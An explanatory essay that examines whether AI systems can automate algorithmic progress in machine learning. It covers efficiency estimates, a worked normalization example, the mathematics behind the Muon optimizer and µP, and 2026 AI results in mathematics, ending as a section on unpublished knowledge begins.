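# Why algorithmic progress in machine learning is hard to automate

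## What algorithmic progress is and how researchers make it

Algorithmic progress in machine learning is improvement in the methods for training a model, rather than in the quality or number of chips. A better method lets a developer reach the same performance with less computation, or better performance with the same computation. The best-known example in language modelling is the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that displaced the older LSTM. Most advances are smaller, such as a different rule for updating the model's internal numbers, a cleaner set of training texts, or a change to one formula inside each layer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists algorithmic advances, computation and data as the three inputs that drive AI progress.

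Human researchers have found nearly all of these methods so far, and AI companies now want AI systems to find the next ones. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". People disagree about whether the search for new methods will be as easy to automate as ordinary programming, and their disagreement is hard to follow without some idea of what the search involves.

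### What happens in a training run

A language model is a very large formula. It takes in text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the formula, which researchers call weights or parameters. The architecture is the formula's structure, which includes the order of its operations and how the result of one layer passes to the next.

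A training run repeats one short cycle many thousands of times. The computer runs a batch of text through the model and compares the model's predicted probabilities with the tokens that came next. The loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. The computer then computes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that shows how the loss would change if that weight moved a little. The optimizer uses the gradient to update the weights. The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent, multiplies each entry by a small number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. Adam, a common alternative, also keeps running averages of earlier gradients and gives each weight its own step size.

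Developers call this long first phase pretraining. Then, in post-training, they shape how the model uses what it has learned, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to mathematics problems.

The cost of pretraining depends mainly on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Total computation is roughly 6 × N × D, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a standard formula for the loss that such a run reaches:

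L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little text. Both shrink as N and D grow, and α and β determine how fast. To represent algorithmic progress, Ho and colleagues let "effective" parameters and "effective" data grow exponentially with the year, so that a model of a given size performs like a larger one from an earlier year.

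Researchers can introduce new methods at almost any step of this process. They can filter the text or generate new text, change a layer, replace the optimizer, or split the same budget differently between N and D. They can also leave pretraining unchanged and improve the steps that follow it.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing such different improvements requires a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the compute-equivalent gain, which is how much additional training computation would have brought the same improvement. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the gain in a way that accounts for model size. For an old method A and a new method A′, the gain is a function f(C) such that training with A′ on C/f(C) of computation matches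 training with A on C.

If the old method reaches a loss of 3.0 with 10^20 FLOP and the new one reaches the same loss with half of that, the gain is 2x. Gains multiply over time, so if methods improve by 3x a year, a developer needs a ninth of the original computation to reach the same loss after two years and a twenty-seventh after three. They also multiply with growth in real computation. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI, puts growth in the training computation of frontier language models at 5x a year since 2020. Together with a 3x yearly gain from methods, that would make "effective compute" grow 15x a year.

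Post-training improvements can also be measured by the increase in training computation that would give the same gain. Davidson and colleagues surveyed techniques such as letting a model use tools or choose among several candidate answers, and found that most were worth more than a fivefold increase, and some more than a twentyfold increase. They based these figures on published results and ran no experiments of their own.

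### How fast methods improve

Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper is the usual starting point. They fitted their formula to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed loss had halved about every eight months, which is slightly under 3x a year. This estimate covers only pretraining, and later ones try to cover more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, placed 179 models on it, and estimated how much less training computation newer models needed to reach the same position. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, used a more direct method. The method is to pick a level of capability, find the model that has reached it with the least computation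 so far, and draw a line through the successive records. In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and added his own guess.

| Source | What the figure covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3x | 1.8x to 5.3x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models at the frontier of capability | 6x | 1x to 50x |
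| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Models with the most efficient methods | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16x or 60x, by method of averaging | 2x to 200x around an overall view of 20x |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The gap between these rates widens as they compound. Over three years, 3x per year gives 27x, 10x per year gives 1,000x and 60x per year gives 216,000x.

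The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI's figure measures how quickly a later developer can reach a level that someone has already reached. A follower has help that the leader lacked, above all the leader's model, whose outputs make good training data. Training a small model on a larger one's outputs is called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's capability for about 3% of its training computation. None of that helps a laboratory that is trying to go beyond the best existing model, so the lower, frontier-based figures are more relevant to the question of who or what will invent the next methods.

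Much of the rest comes from thin data. Companies seldom publish how much computation they used, and benchmarks become too easy to be useful within a year or two. The 6x estimate, for example, depends heavily on a few models. Ho and colleagues wrote capability as k × log(computation) + b, where k measures how much capability rises with computation and b measures the quality of the methods. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. They estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Meta's Llama models, twelve models in all, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. Using only the Llama 2 family gives 4x, and using only Llama 3.1 gives 20x. A lower k gives a higher estimate because computation then accounts for less of the improvement and better methods account for more.

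Estimating the rate of progress by drawing a line through record-holding models can produce misleading results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used perhaps a fifth of the training computation. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million-fold, in a year. That rate is not credible, and smaller errors of the same kind affect the more plausible estimates. Epoch AI also reports Parker Whitfill's objection that the 2024 estimate relies on the false assumption that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. After correcting for this, the true rate might be up to nine times slower than estimated.

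*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares the 2024 figure with two others that seem to confirm it: a guess of about 4x a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3x from falling prices. The agreement is weaker than it appears because prices reflect the cost of running a model, while the 2024 figure concerns the cost of training one.

Even with perfect data, there would be no single rate of algorithmic progress, because the rate depends on how progress is measured. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an early measurement in image recognition, a 44-fold fall in the computation needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. Better methods look unimportant if the target is easy enough for old methods to reach with modestly more computation, and they get nearly all the credit if the target is so hard that old methods might never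 reach it. The choice of task also matters. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the error in predicting text fell fairly steadily, while the length of text that models could handle grew slowly until about 2022 and then rose sharply. The gain can also depend on the size of the training run. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with computation, so part of what looks like a stream of new inventions may be the effect of running old ones at larger scale.

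Epoch AI's *AI software progress* includes improvements in data quality in its definition of algorithmic progress, and Anson Ho suspects that better data accounts for most of the recent gains. If he is right, much of the work is cleaning, choosing and generating text and practice problems, and less of it is inventing equations.

Together, the estimates support roughly a several-fold improvement in efficiency each year, but they don't pin down the rate much more precisely. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) modelled whether AI research could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips and staff once AI systems do part of it. Uncertainty about the yearly rate of efficiency progress produced 45% of the uncertainty in his answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

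### One small change, from idea to adoption

A transformer passes lists of numbers from layer to layer, and training becomes unstable if the numbers grow or shrink too much along the way. A common remedy, layer normalization, subtracts the list's mean from every entry and then divides by the standard deviation. A researcher might suspect that the subtraction is unnecessary and want to divide by the root mean square alone. This change, called RMSNorm, is part of the modern transformer that Gundlach and colleagues use as a reference.

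Coming up with an idea requires little besides thought. For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), David Owen asked eight AI researchers about their work. Six stressed the importance of planning and hypotheses, but their descriptions suggested that these take little of a project's time. Choosing one idea over dozens of others is harder, and requires what researchers call taste.

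The researcher next works out how the new formula behaves, which takes only a few lines of algebra. Doubling every entry in the list also doubles the root mean square, so the output stays the same, and the new formula protects against swelling as well as the old one did. Layer normalization also cancels a constant added to every entry, but the new formula does not. The researcher has now turned a hunch into a testable prediction that training will stay stable and each step will run slightly faster, unless the lists tend to drift in one direction.

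Then someone has to write the code, including a version that runs fast on the chips. All eight of Owen's interviewees described engineering and debugging as time-consuming, and it stayed at the core of their work even as they became more senior. One had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single idea, sparse attention. With the worst errors, the program runs without warnings and the loss falls, but a mathematical mistake in one line makes the result wrong. Another interviewee thought this was a particular problem for automation, because when an AI agent reports that a new architecture failed, the researcher cannot tell whether the architecture is bad or the agent made a mistake.

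The first test is a small run. A run with 30 million parameters and 20 tokens of text per parameter takes about 10^17 FLOP by the 6ND rule, a small amount of compute by the standards of the field. Gundlach and colleagues worked at this scale, with transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters.

A single small run shows almost nothing, though, because researchers need to tune the old method as carefully as the new one. The best learning rate may differ between the two, and if a researcher tries eight settings for the new formula and one for the old, the new formula may win only because it was tuned more. A fair comparison might take five learning rates and three random starting points for each version, or thirty runs in total. Gundlach and colleagues tuned learning rates separately for each family of models and fitted a curve relating learning rate to model size. They also found that the LSTM,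 the old method in their comparison, did materially better without dropout, a precaution against memorising small datasets that the LSTM literature had recommended. If they had used dropout, they would have overstated the transformer's advantage.

The researcher then reads off how much computation each version needed to reach the same loss. If the old formula took 1.0 × 10^17 FLOP and the new one 0.9 × 10^17, the gain is 1.1x, but runs that differ only in their random starting points may vary by as much. Small gains are normal. Most of the single changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave a gain of less than 2x, and the common learning-rate schedules hardly differed from one another.

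If the result holds up, the team repeats the comparison on larger models, and computation becomes the main cost. Training a model with a billion parameters, again on 20 tokens per parameter, takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, some 1,100 times as much as one small run and about 37 times as much as all thirty together. Teams do these larger runs because some methods lose part or all of their advantage in larger models, while others do nothing useful until the model is large. Somebody also has to watch the large runs, and Chan and colleagues note that this involves rules of thumb and interventions on the fly.

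The people responsible for the next major model decide whether to adopt a change. They must make it work with the other new changes, and gains do not simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they had measured individually, the measured gain was 7.9x, while the product of the individual gains was 21.7x. A failure at this stage can waste a very large budget, so the team may well leave out a 1.1x improvement that shows any hint of instability. Either way, the results inform the next round of ideas.

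### Three things that "automate" can mean

In the narrowest sense, an AI system does single tasks that a researcher hands over, such as writing the normalization layer or finding a bug. This is already common. Chan and colleagues report that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Owen showed his eight interviewees several such tasks, including adding sparse attention to an existing model and evaluating the result. Six of them thought a system that could do such tasks unaided would automate a substantial part of their hours. Their estimates varied widely. One said 60% of their time, and another said "hours or days in a multi-month project". In August 2024, six of the eight also doubted that systems would be able to do such tasks unaided soon. By early 2026, Amodei was saying that some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI.

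In a wider sense, the AI system carries out a specified project. A person sets the problem and the metric, for example getting a certain model below a certain loss on a fixed budget, and the system comes up with ideas, writes the code, runs the experiments and analyzes the results. Researchers who test AI agents mostly use fixed-metric tasks like this. One of Owen's interviewees described a version with less guidance, in which the agent has to work out how to raise a model's score on some test from 75% to 80%. The interviewee expected such tasks to be more common in practice and harder to automate.

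In the widest sense, the system runs a research programme. It decides what to work on and what would count as success, drops lines of work that aren't producing results, and continues this work for months. Teams of artificial researchers that carry out every part of the process are at this far end of the scale, according to Chan and colleagues.

Claims about one of these senses do not carry over to the next. If AI removed 60% of a researcher's hours and left the rest unchanged, projects would go at most two and a half times as fast. Tadepalli finds a similar limit in his model of a whole laboratory. He treats research as a set of interdependent tasks, so doing more of one cannot fully make up for doing too little of another. With his value for how well tasks can substitute for each other, automating half of them raises research output to at most about six times the human level, however many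 copies of the AI are running. The model leaves out the computation that experiments use, so the real ceiling could be lower.

### The argument and its rivals

The case for expecting algorithmic progress to resist automation, in the wider senses of the word, has these steps:

1. Finding better training methods takes nontrivial mathematics.
2. It takes technical knowledge that changes from month to month and often goes unpublished.
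3. It takes judgement that experienced researchers show in their work but cannot fully put into words.
4. AI systems will lack at least one of these for a long time, and will not be able to make up for it with speed, numbers or brute search.
5. So AI systems will not take over algorithmic progress soon, even where they take over much of the coding.

People who make the argument usually state the first three steps but not the fourth, although the argument depends heavily on it. The first three describe how humans work. In the normalization example, the researcher used algebra to decide which variant to try and what to watch for. A system that could test forty variants of the same formula with little compute might have found the good one without algebra, though someone would first have had to decide that normalization was worth forty tests.

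One opposing view is that the work is less demanding than the first three steps suggest. On this view, most advances were simple ideas that someone checked against a measurable loss, so a tireless agent that can write code and read a loss curve is well placed to find more. If that is right and the tests need little compute, progress should speed up sharply once agents can propose and test ideas by themselves. Another view is that experiments, rather than thinking, limit the rate of progress. If large runs are the bottleneck, even a flawless artificial researcher would spend most of its time waiting for results. Anson Ho leans toward this second view. He guesses that compute shortages will strongly limit any runaway acceleration, though he leaves a lot of room for disagreement.

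## The case from mathematics

The argument that algorithmic progress will resist automation begins with the claim that finding better training methods takes nontrivial mathematics. Two recent methods are good evidence for this. One is Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to *MeqMuon* (2026), a paper on a Muon variant, the developers of the large models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 use Muon. The other is maximal update parametrization (µP), a set of rules for changing learning rates as a model gets wider. Both methods look arbitrary without their derivations, and it is hard to imagine anyone finding them by changing formulas at random.

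### Why Muon changes the gradient

Most of a transformer's weights are in matrices. A hidden layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers x, by a weight matrix W to produce the output Wx. The gradient for W is a matrix G of the same shape, and like any matrix it has a singular value decomposition, G = UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular directions in the input, the columns of U are perpendicular directions in the output, and the diagonal of Σ contains the singular values, which are non-negative numbers σ₁, σ₂ and so on. If an input points along the first column of V, G maps it to the direction of the first column of U and multiplies its length by σ₁.

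Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of G from the weights. It therefore moves a long way in the few directions with large singular values and hardly at all in the others. Muon keeps U and V but sets every singular value to 1, so it subtracts a multiple of UVᵀ. (In practice Muon first averages recent gradients into a momentum matrix and does this to the average.)

Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Old Optimizer, New Norm*, explain this through the meaning of "steepest" in steepest descent. A small change ΔW to the weights changes the loss by about ⟨G, ΔW⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries of the gradient G and ΔW. Finding the step that lowers the loss most requires a limit on the step's size, and the answer depends on how size is measured. If size is the root of the sum of squared entries, the best step points along −G, which is plain gradient descent. If size is the largest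 absolute entry, the best step moves every weight by the same amount, opposite to the sign of its gradient. Adam does this when its running averages are switched off. Muon's update comes from measuring size with the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch any input.

The derivation is short. Write the step as ΔW = −T, where T has a spectral norm of at most 1. To first order, the loss falls by

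⟨G, T⟩ = σ₁(u₁ᵀTv₁) + σ₂(u₂ᵀTv₂) + …

where uᵢ and vᵢ are the columns of U and V. Each vᵢ has length 1 and T cannot make it longer. Each uᵢ also has length 1, so no bracket can exceed 1, and the whole sum cannot exceed σ₁ + σ₂ + …. The matrix UVᵀ sends every vᵢ to its uᵢ, which makes every bracket equal to 1 and reaches the maximum. *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) gets the same answer from von Neumann's trace inequality, the general form of this bound. For a gradient with singular values 3 and 1, UVᵀ lowers the loss by 4 units, while the gradient itself, scaled down to the same spectral norm, lowers it by about 3.3.

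Why limit the spectral norm rather than something else? A layer's output feeds the next layer, and the spectral norm of an update limits how far that update can push the output for any input of a given length. *What’s Muon?*, an explanation by one of the optimizer's contributors, treats this as the natural choice when ordinary length is the right way to measure inputs and outputs. Bernstein and Newhouse prove something firmer for a simple case. For a linear model with squared error and normalized inputs, the loss after an update is at most

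L(W) + ⟨G, ΔW⟩ + ½ (d_in/d_out) ‖ΔW‖²

where d_in and d_out are the lengths of the input and output lists and ‖ΔW‖ is the spectral norm. The update that makes this bound smallest is a multiple of −UVᵀ. Deep networks with other losses need heavier mathematics.

The same matrix appears in Shampoo, an optimizer published in 2018. Shampoo accumulates the products GGᵀ and GᵀG over training, then multiplies the gradient G on the left by the inverse fourth root of the first and on the right by that of the second. Bernstein and Newhouse pointed out that without the accumulation, each root contributes Σ^(−1/2), and together they cancel the Σ in G = UΣVᵀ, leaving UVᵀ. A variant of Shampoo won one track of a 2024 competition for training algorithms, so the derivation explained part of what a successful method was doing and made possible a version that needs less computation.

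### Computing the update without a decomposition

Computing a full singular value decomposition for every matrix at every training step would take far too long. In an appendix, Bernstein and Newhouse listed alternatives, among them a Newton–Schulz iteration, and Jordan and colleagues built Muon around it. One divides G by the root of the sum of its squared entries, so that no singular value exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats

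X → 1.5X − 0.5XXᵀX

This takes only matrix multiplications, which AI chips do very quickly. If X has the singular value decomposition USVᵀ, then XXᵀX equals US³Vᵀ, because UᵀU and VᵀV are identity matrices. One step therefore gives U(1.5S − 0.5S³)Vᵀ, which keeps U and V the same and changes every singular value x to 1.5x − 0.5x³. With repeated steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. All the non-zero values approach 1, so X approaches UVᵀ without computing U or V.

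The cubic is slow on small values. It multiplies a tiny number by about 1.5 each time, so a singular value of 0.01 needs ten steps to get past 0.5. Muon uses a fifth-degree polynomial:

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

This multiplies tiny values by more than three, so in the five steps that Muon normally takes, 0.01 goes to 0.03, 0.12, 0.40, 1.09 and 0.70. But the values never settle at 1. Starting from 0.5, they go to 1.19, 0.90, 0.82, 0.94 and 0.77. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) describes the coefficients as a compromise that maximizes speed near zero while keeping the iteration stable. According to Lingle's *AdamW or Muon?*, the resulting singular values are mostly between 0.7 and 1.3.

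Muon's designers accepted errors of this size because they saw no harm to the loss in their training runs. Five steps of the iteration add less than 1% to the arithmetic of a typical language-model run.

### Carrying a learning rate to a larger model

µP addresses a practical problem. Developers can afford to try dozens of learning rates on a small model but not on their largest one, and with the usual setup the best rate for a narrow model is too high for a wide one. Greg Yang, Edward Hu and colleagues worked out how to correct for this from a theory of networks whose width goes to infinity. A rough version of the argument needs only some counting.

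In a hidden layer with n inputs and n outputs, where each input is about 1 in size, the initial weights are random numbers of size about 1/√n. Each output is then a sum of n terms with random signs. Most of these terms cancel, so the total is about √n × 1/√n = 1 at any width.

Adam's first update changes every weight by about the learning rate η. For a single training example, the gradient for the weight that joins input j to output i is δᵢxⱼ, where δᵢ measures how the loss depends on output i. All the weights into output i share δᵢ, so their changes either all match the signs of their inputs or all oppose them. When the same input comes through again, the n small changes add up, and each output moves by about η × n. If a developer widens the layer from 256 to 4,096 without changing η, the outputs move sixteen times as far, and training may diverge.

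The remedy is to make η proportional to 1/n. A rate of 0.01 at width 256 becomes 0.000625 at width 4,096.

Other layers need different treatment. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, receives an input with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Only one weight contributes to each output, so nothing accumulates with width and the learning rate stays the same. In the final layer, the initial weights have to shrink in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, because after some training the signals arriving there line up with the weights. The name "maximal update" refers to the aim of making every layer change as much as possible without the changes growing as the model widens.

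In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues tuned a model of 40 million parameters, transferred the settings to one of 6.7 billion, and beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7% as much computation as the pretraining. This is among the best evidence that theory is useful in deep learning. Without the theory, a search over small models would have found the best learning rate for small models, but would not have shown that this rate would fail on a large one. A researcher could have measured the trend at several widths instead, much as Gundlach and colleagues did in fitting learning rate to model size, but would have had to repeat the measurements for each optimizer and would not have known to treat the layers differently.

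The two pieces of mathematics can also be combined. In 2023 Yang, James Simon and Jeremy Bernstein restated µP as a condition on spectral norms, and *Remark #1* (2026), a blog post, applies that condition to Muon. For a square hidden layer, an update should have the same spectral norm at every width. Adam's update in the example above has a spectral norm of about ηn, so its learning rate has to fall as the width grows. UVᵀ has a spectral norm of 1 at every width, so Muon's learning rate should not need to change.

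### Where the derivations stop

Large developers use a different form of Muon. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* describes the convention, which came from Moonlight, an earlier model from Kimi's developer. The convention multiplies UVᵀ by a factor that depends on the matrix's shape, so that the average size of an entry matches what AdamW, the common variant of Adam, would produce. Developers can then reuse settings tuned for AdamW. For an m × n matrix the factor is ρ√max(m,n), and *MeqMuon* gives ρ as 0.2 for Kimi K2 and 0.18 for DeepSeek-V4. But for a square matrix this makes the spectral norm grow with the square root of the width. The norm doubles between widths of 1,024 and 4,096, so satisfying the spectral condition would require halving the learning rate. PyTorch, a machine-learning library, offers three scaling rules for Muon: this one, one that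 Bernstein derived from the spectral norm, and Jordan's original rule, which is the default. Each has a rationale, but a developer has to train models to find out which gives the lowest loss.

The idea of replacing a gradient with UVᵀ predates Muon, and David Carlson and colleagues used it in 2015 to train other kinds of models. Mark Tuddenham and colleagues tried it on neural networks in 2022 and reported that, in their best setup, well-tuned gradient descent with momentum still did better. They orthogonalized each gradient and then averaged the results, while Muon averages first and then orthogonalizes. The steepest-descent derivation doesn't show which order is better, because it leaves out averaging. Bernstein and Newhouse acknowledge that the exact role of the averages "is perhaps still an open problem".

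Muon's users also learned by trial to train the embedding and the final layer with AdamW instead. Bernstein and Newhouse (2024), in *Modular Duality in Deep Learning*, choose a norm for each layer according to what the layer does, which gives a reason to treat the embedding differently. The exception for the final layer came from experiments. Convergence theory came later still. Li and Hong (2025), in *A Note on the Convergence of Muon*, cite the optimizer's success in training large models as their reason for analysing it. *What really matters in matrix-whitening optimizers?* is about which ingredient of such methods makes them effective.

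Adam has an even looser connection to its theory. Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published it in 2015 with a proof that, on a simple class of problems, its average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice of weights. In 2018 Sashank Reddi, Satyen Kale and Sanjiv Kumar showed that the proof was wrong. Adam divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of squared gradients. The proof assumed that the resulting step size never rises, but it can rise when a large gradient fades from the average.

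"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" gives a counterexample with a single parameter, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss has a slope of 3 on every third step and a slope of −1 on the other two. The slopes add up to 1 over each cycle, so the best value is −1. Suppose Adam uses no momentum and gives each new squared gradient a weight of 0.9 in its average. On the step with the large slope, Adam divides 3 by about 2.9 and lowers the parameter by 1.05 times the learning rate. On the next two steps, it raises the parameter by 0.76 and 0.97 times the learning rate. The parameter therefore rises over each cycle and ends up at +1, the worst allowed value.

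Reddi, Kale and Kumar proposed a repair, but most practitioners kept using Adam and AdamW without it because these trained their models well. The original proof could not have been the reason Adam worked. Examples like the one above require rare, informative gradients and an average with an unusually short memory, conditions that language-model training evidently does not closely match.

Some researchers conclude that deep learning isn't well posed as applied mathematics. Applied mathematics works best when someone can write down equations that describe the system and solve them. Deep learning results depend on the structure of human text or photographs, and nobody has equations for that structure. The history of computer vision gives this view some support. In the 1980s many capable people treated vision as a problem in geometry, multi-scale analysis and control theory, but the big advances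 in recognition came later, from learning on large collections of images. Even successful methods can lack a settled explanation. A residual connection just adds a layer's input to its output, but people still argue about why it helps so much.

Mathematical theory can sometimes make useful predictions in advance. µP, for example, gave useful hyperparameter values for a model that nobody had yet trained. Theory seems to do well when the answer depends on quantities with exact definitions, such as widths and norms, and badly when it depends on the data. Overall, mathematics has been better at suggesting new methods and explaining why some work than at predicting which ones will work.

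This weakens the argument against automation in one respect, since an AI system that was bad at mathematics would still have plenty of productive work to do. It also means that even strong mathematical ability would not be enough to identify which methods work.

### What AI systems did in mathematics in 2026

In *Automated Mathematics and the Reconfiguration of Proof and Labor*, Rodrigo Ochigame (2023) knew of no important theorem first proved by a deeply automated search with limited human guidance. Early claims were modest. For example, The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* covered a single problem in algebraic geometry, and peer review was still pending.

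The best AI system solved about 5% of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a problem set from Epoch AI, when the tier launched in July 2025. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026 and then solved the one remaining problem that no system had solved, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI checked the answers against reference answers, so the score does not show that the reasoning behind them was sound. The reference material also needed checking, and Epoch AI's June 2026 revision addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

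On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments so that a program can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* noted in November that confirming the October results could still take some time.

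The largest claim concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the hypothesis. He published the proof only as Lean code, which runs to about 17 million lines. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he did so because the written version was an unreadable machine-generated draft of more than 250,000 pages.

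Lean's users checked the code within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, expresses "full confidence" in the proof. (Mathlib is Lean users' shared library of mathematics.) Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem is identical to Mathlib's definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which specialists had vetted beforehand. Several proof checkers by different programmers then accepted the proof, including two whose developers have formally proved that the checkers cannot accept a false proof.

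*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives a more detailed log of checks that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He found that the five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Two older checkers declined the file because they did not support one of its constructions, but a newer version of one of them accepted it. He also notes that the "generalized" hypothesis in the proof covers only one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

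Formal acceptance will take longer. The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). To qualify for the institute's million-dollar prize, a proof must appear in a suitable publication, stand for at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians. These rules have little bearing on whether this proof is correct. Most of the remaining work is understanding it, and thezvi, a newsletter on AI, reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

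A specialist, Alpöge, steered the project, so it doesn't fully meet Ochigame's description of a deeply automated search, but the decisive technical work seems to have come from Claude. According to Hindustan Times's account of the note, Alpöge chose the starting point, a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's method relies on a calculus technique that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says he is not yet expert in the parts it worked out.

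After this, it is hard to argue that AI systems will lack the mathematics needed for algorithmic progress. Deriving Muon takes undergraduate linear algebra. The full theory behind µP is harder, but still much easier than proving the Riemann hypothesis. New methods may well require nontrivial mathematics, but by late 2026 that was no longer much of a reason to expect that humans would have to find them.

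### Checking a proof and checking a training method

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, extrapolates from mathematics to deep learning. The main difficulty is that mathematicians and deep learning researchers have different ways of finding out that an idea is wrong.

The Riemann proof, which filled about 62 gigabytes in exported form, was an extreme test of checking in mathematics. One checker went through all of it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, as Sutherland recorded, and another took 28 minutes on 80. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check and should get the same answer, without having to understand the argument, be an expert in the field or trust Alpöge.

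Humans still have one job, which is to confirm that the statement in the code is the one they care about. Ochigame described this job three years earlier. It was manageable for the Riemann hypothesis because Mathlib's definition fits in a few lines.

To state as a theorem that Muon trains language models better than AdamW at large scale, one would have to specify the data, the architecture, the model size and both optimizers' settings, and no one has a mathematical description of the data. Lean could check that UVᵀ maximizes ⟨G, T⟩ under a limit on the spectral norm. It could also check a theorem about convergence, and would presumably have caught the error in Adam's proof. But neither theorem implies that a model trained on real text will reach a lower loss.

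The evidence for that has to come from training runs. These are less reliable than a proof checker because random variation, uneven tuning and dependence on scale can all affect the result, as they did in the normalization example. Runs are also slow. Training that example's billion-parameter model once would take three and a half days on a single chip sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second. Estimates of Muon's advantage at larger scale come from comparing runs like these.

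The difference affects both how people check results and how AI systems improve at each kind of work. A developer can let a model attempt a million proofs, keep those that the checker accepts, and train on them. The checker is reliable however difficult the proof, and a failed attempt wastes only computation. A system could learn about training methods in a similar way from small runs, which take little computation. But it would learn how to lower the loss of small models, and some of these gains disappear at the size developers care about.

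Some algorithmic progress resembles mathematics in that researchers can decide whether an idea is sound without a large training run. *Gram Newton-Schulz* rearranges Muon's iteration into a mathematically equivalent form that is up to twice as fast. Researchers can prove that two formulas are equal, and measuring their speed takes only seconds. A little testing is still needed because chips round their numbers, so formulas that are equal on paper can behave differently in low precision. AI systems that are strong at mathematics should be useful for work like this very soon, if they aren't already.

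AI systems might also help by finding more results like µP, which let developers replace many expensive runs with a calculation. If they could derive reliable rules for how other settings change with scale, they would need fewer experiments, and skill in proving theorems would matter much more. Such rules would still rest on assumptions about real networks. The theorems behind µP describe the limit of infinite width, but developers also make their models deeper and train them for longer. Yang, Hu and colleagues had to test by experiment how far their settings carried over when depth and training length changed.

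## The case from fast-moving and unpublished knowledge

Much of what a researcher relies on in a training run goes out of date within months, unlike Muon's derivation, which will still be correct in ten years. The next step in the argument is that AI systems will lag behind people at the frontier because they cannot have learned what those people know. There are three gaps in what the systems know: results newer than their training data, methods kept secret by the company that found them, and local facts about one codebase, one cluster of chips or one mix of data. Each gap has its own remedy, and some remedies work better than others.

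### Results newer than the training data

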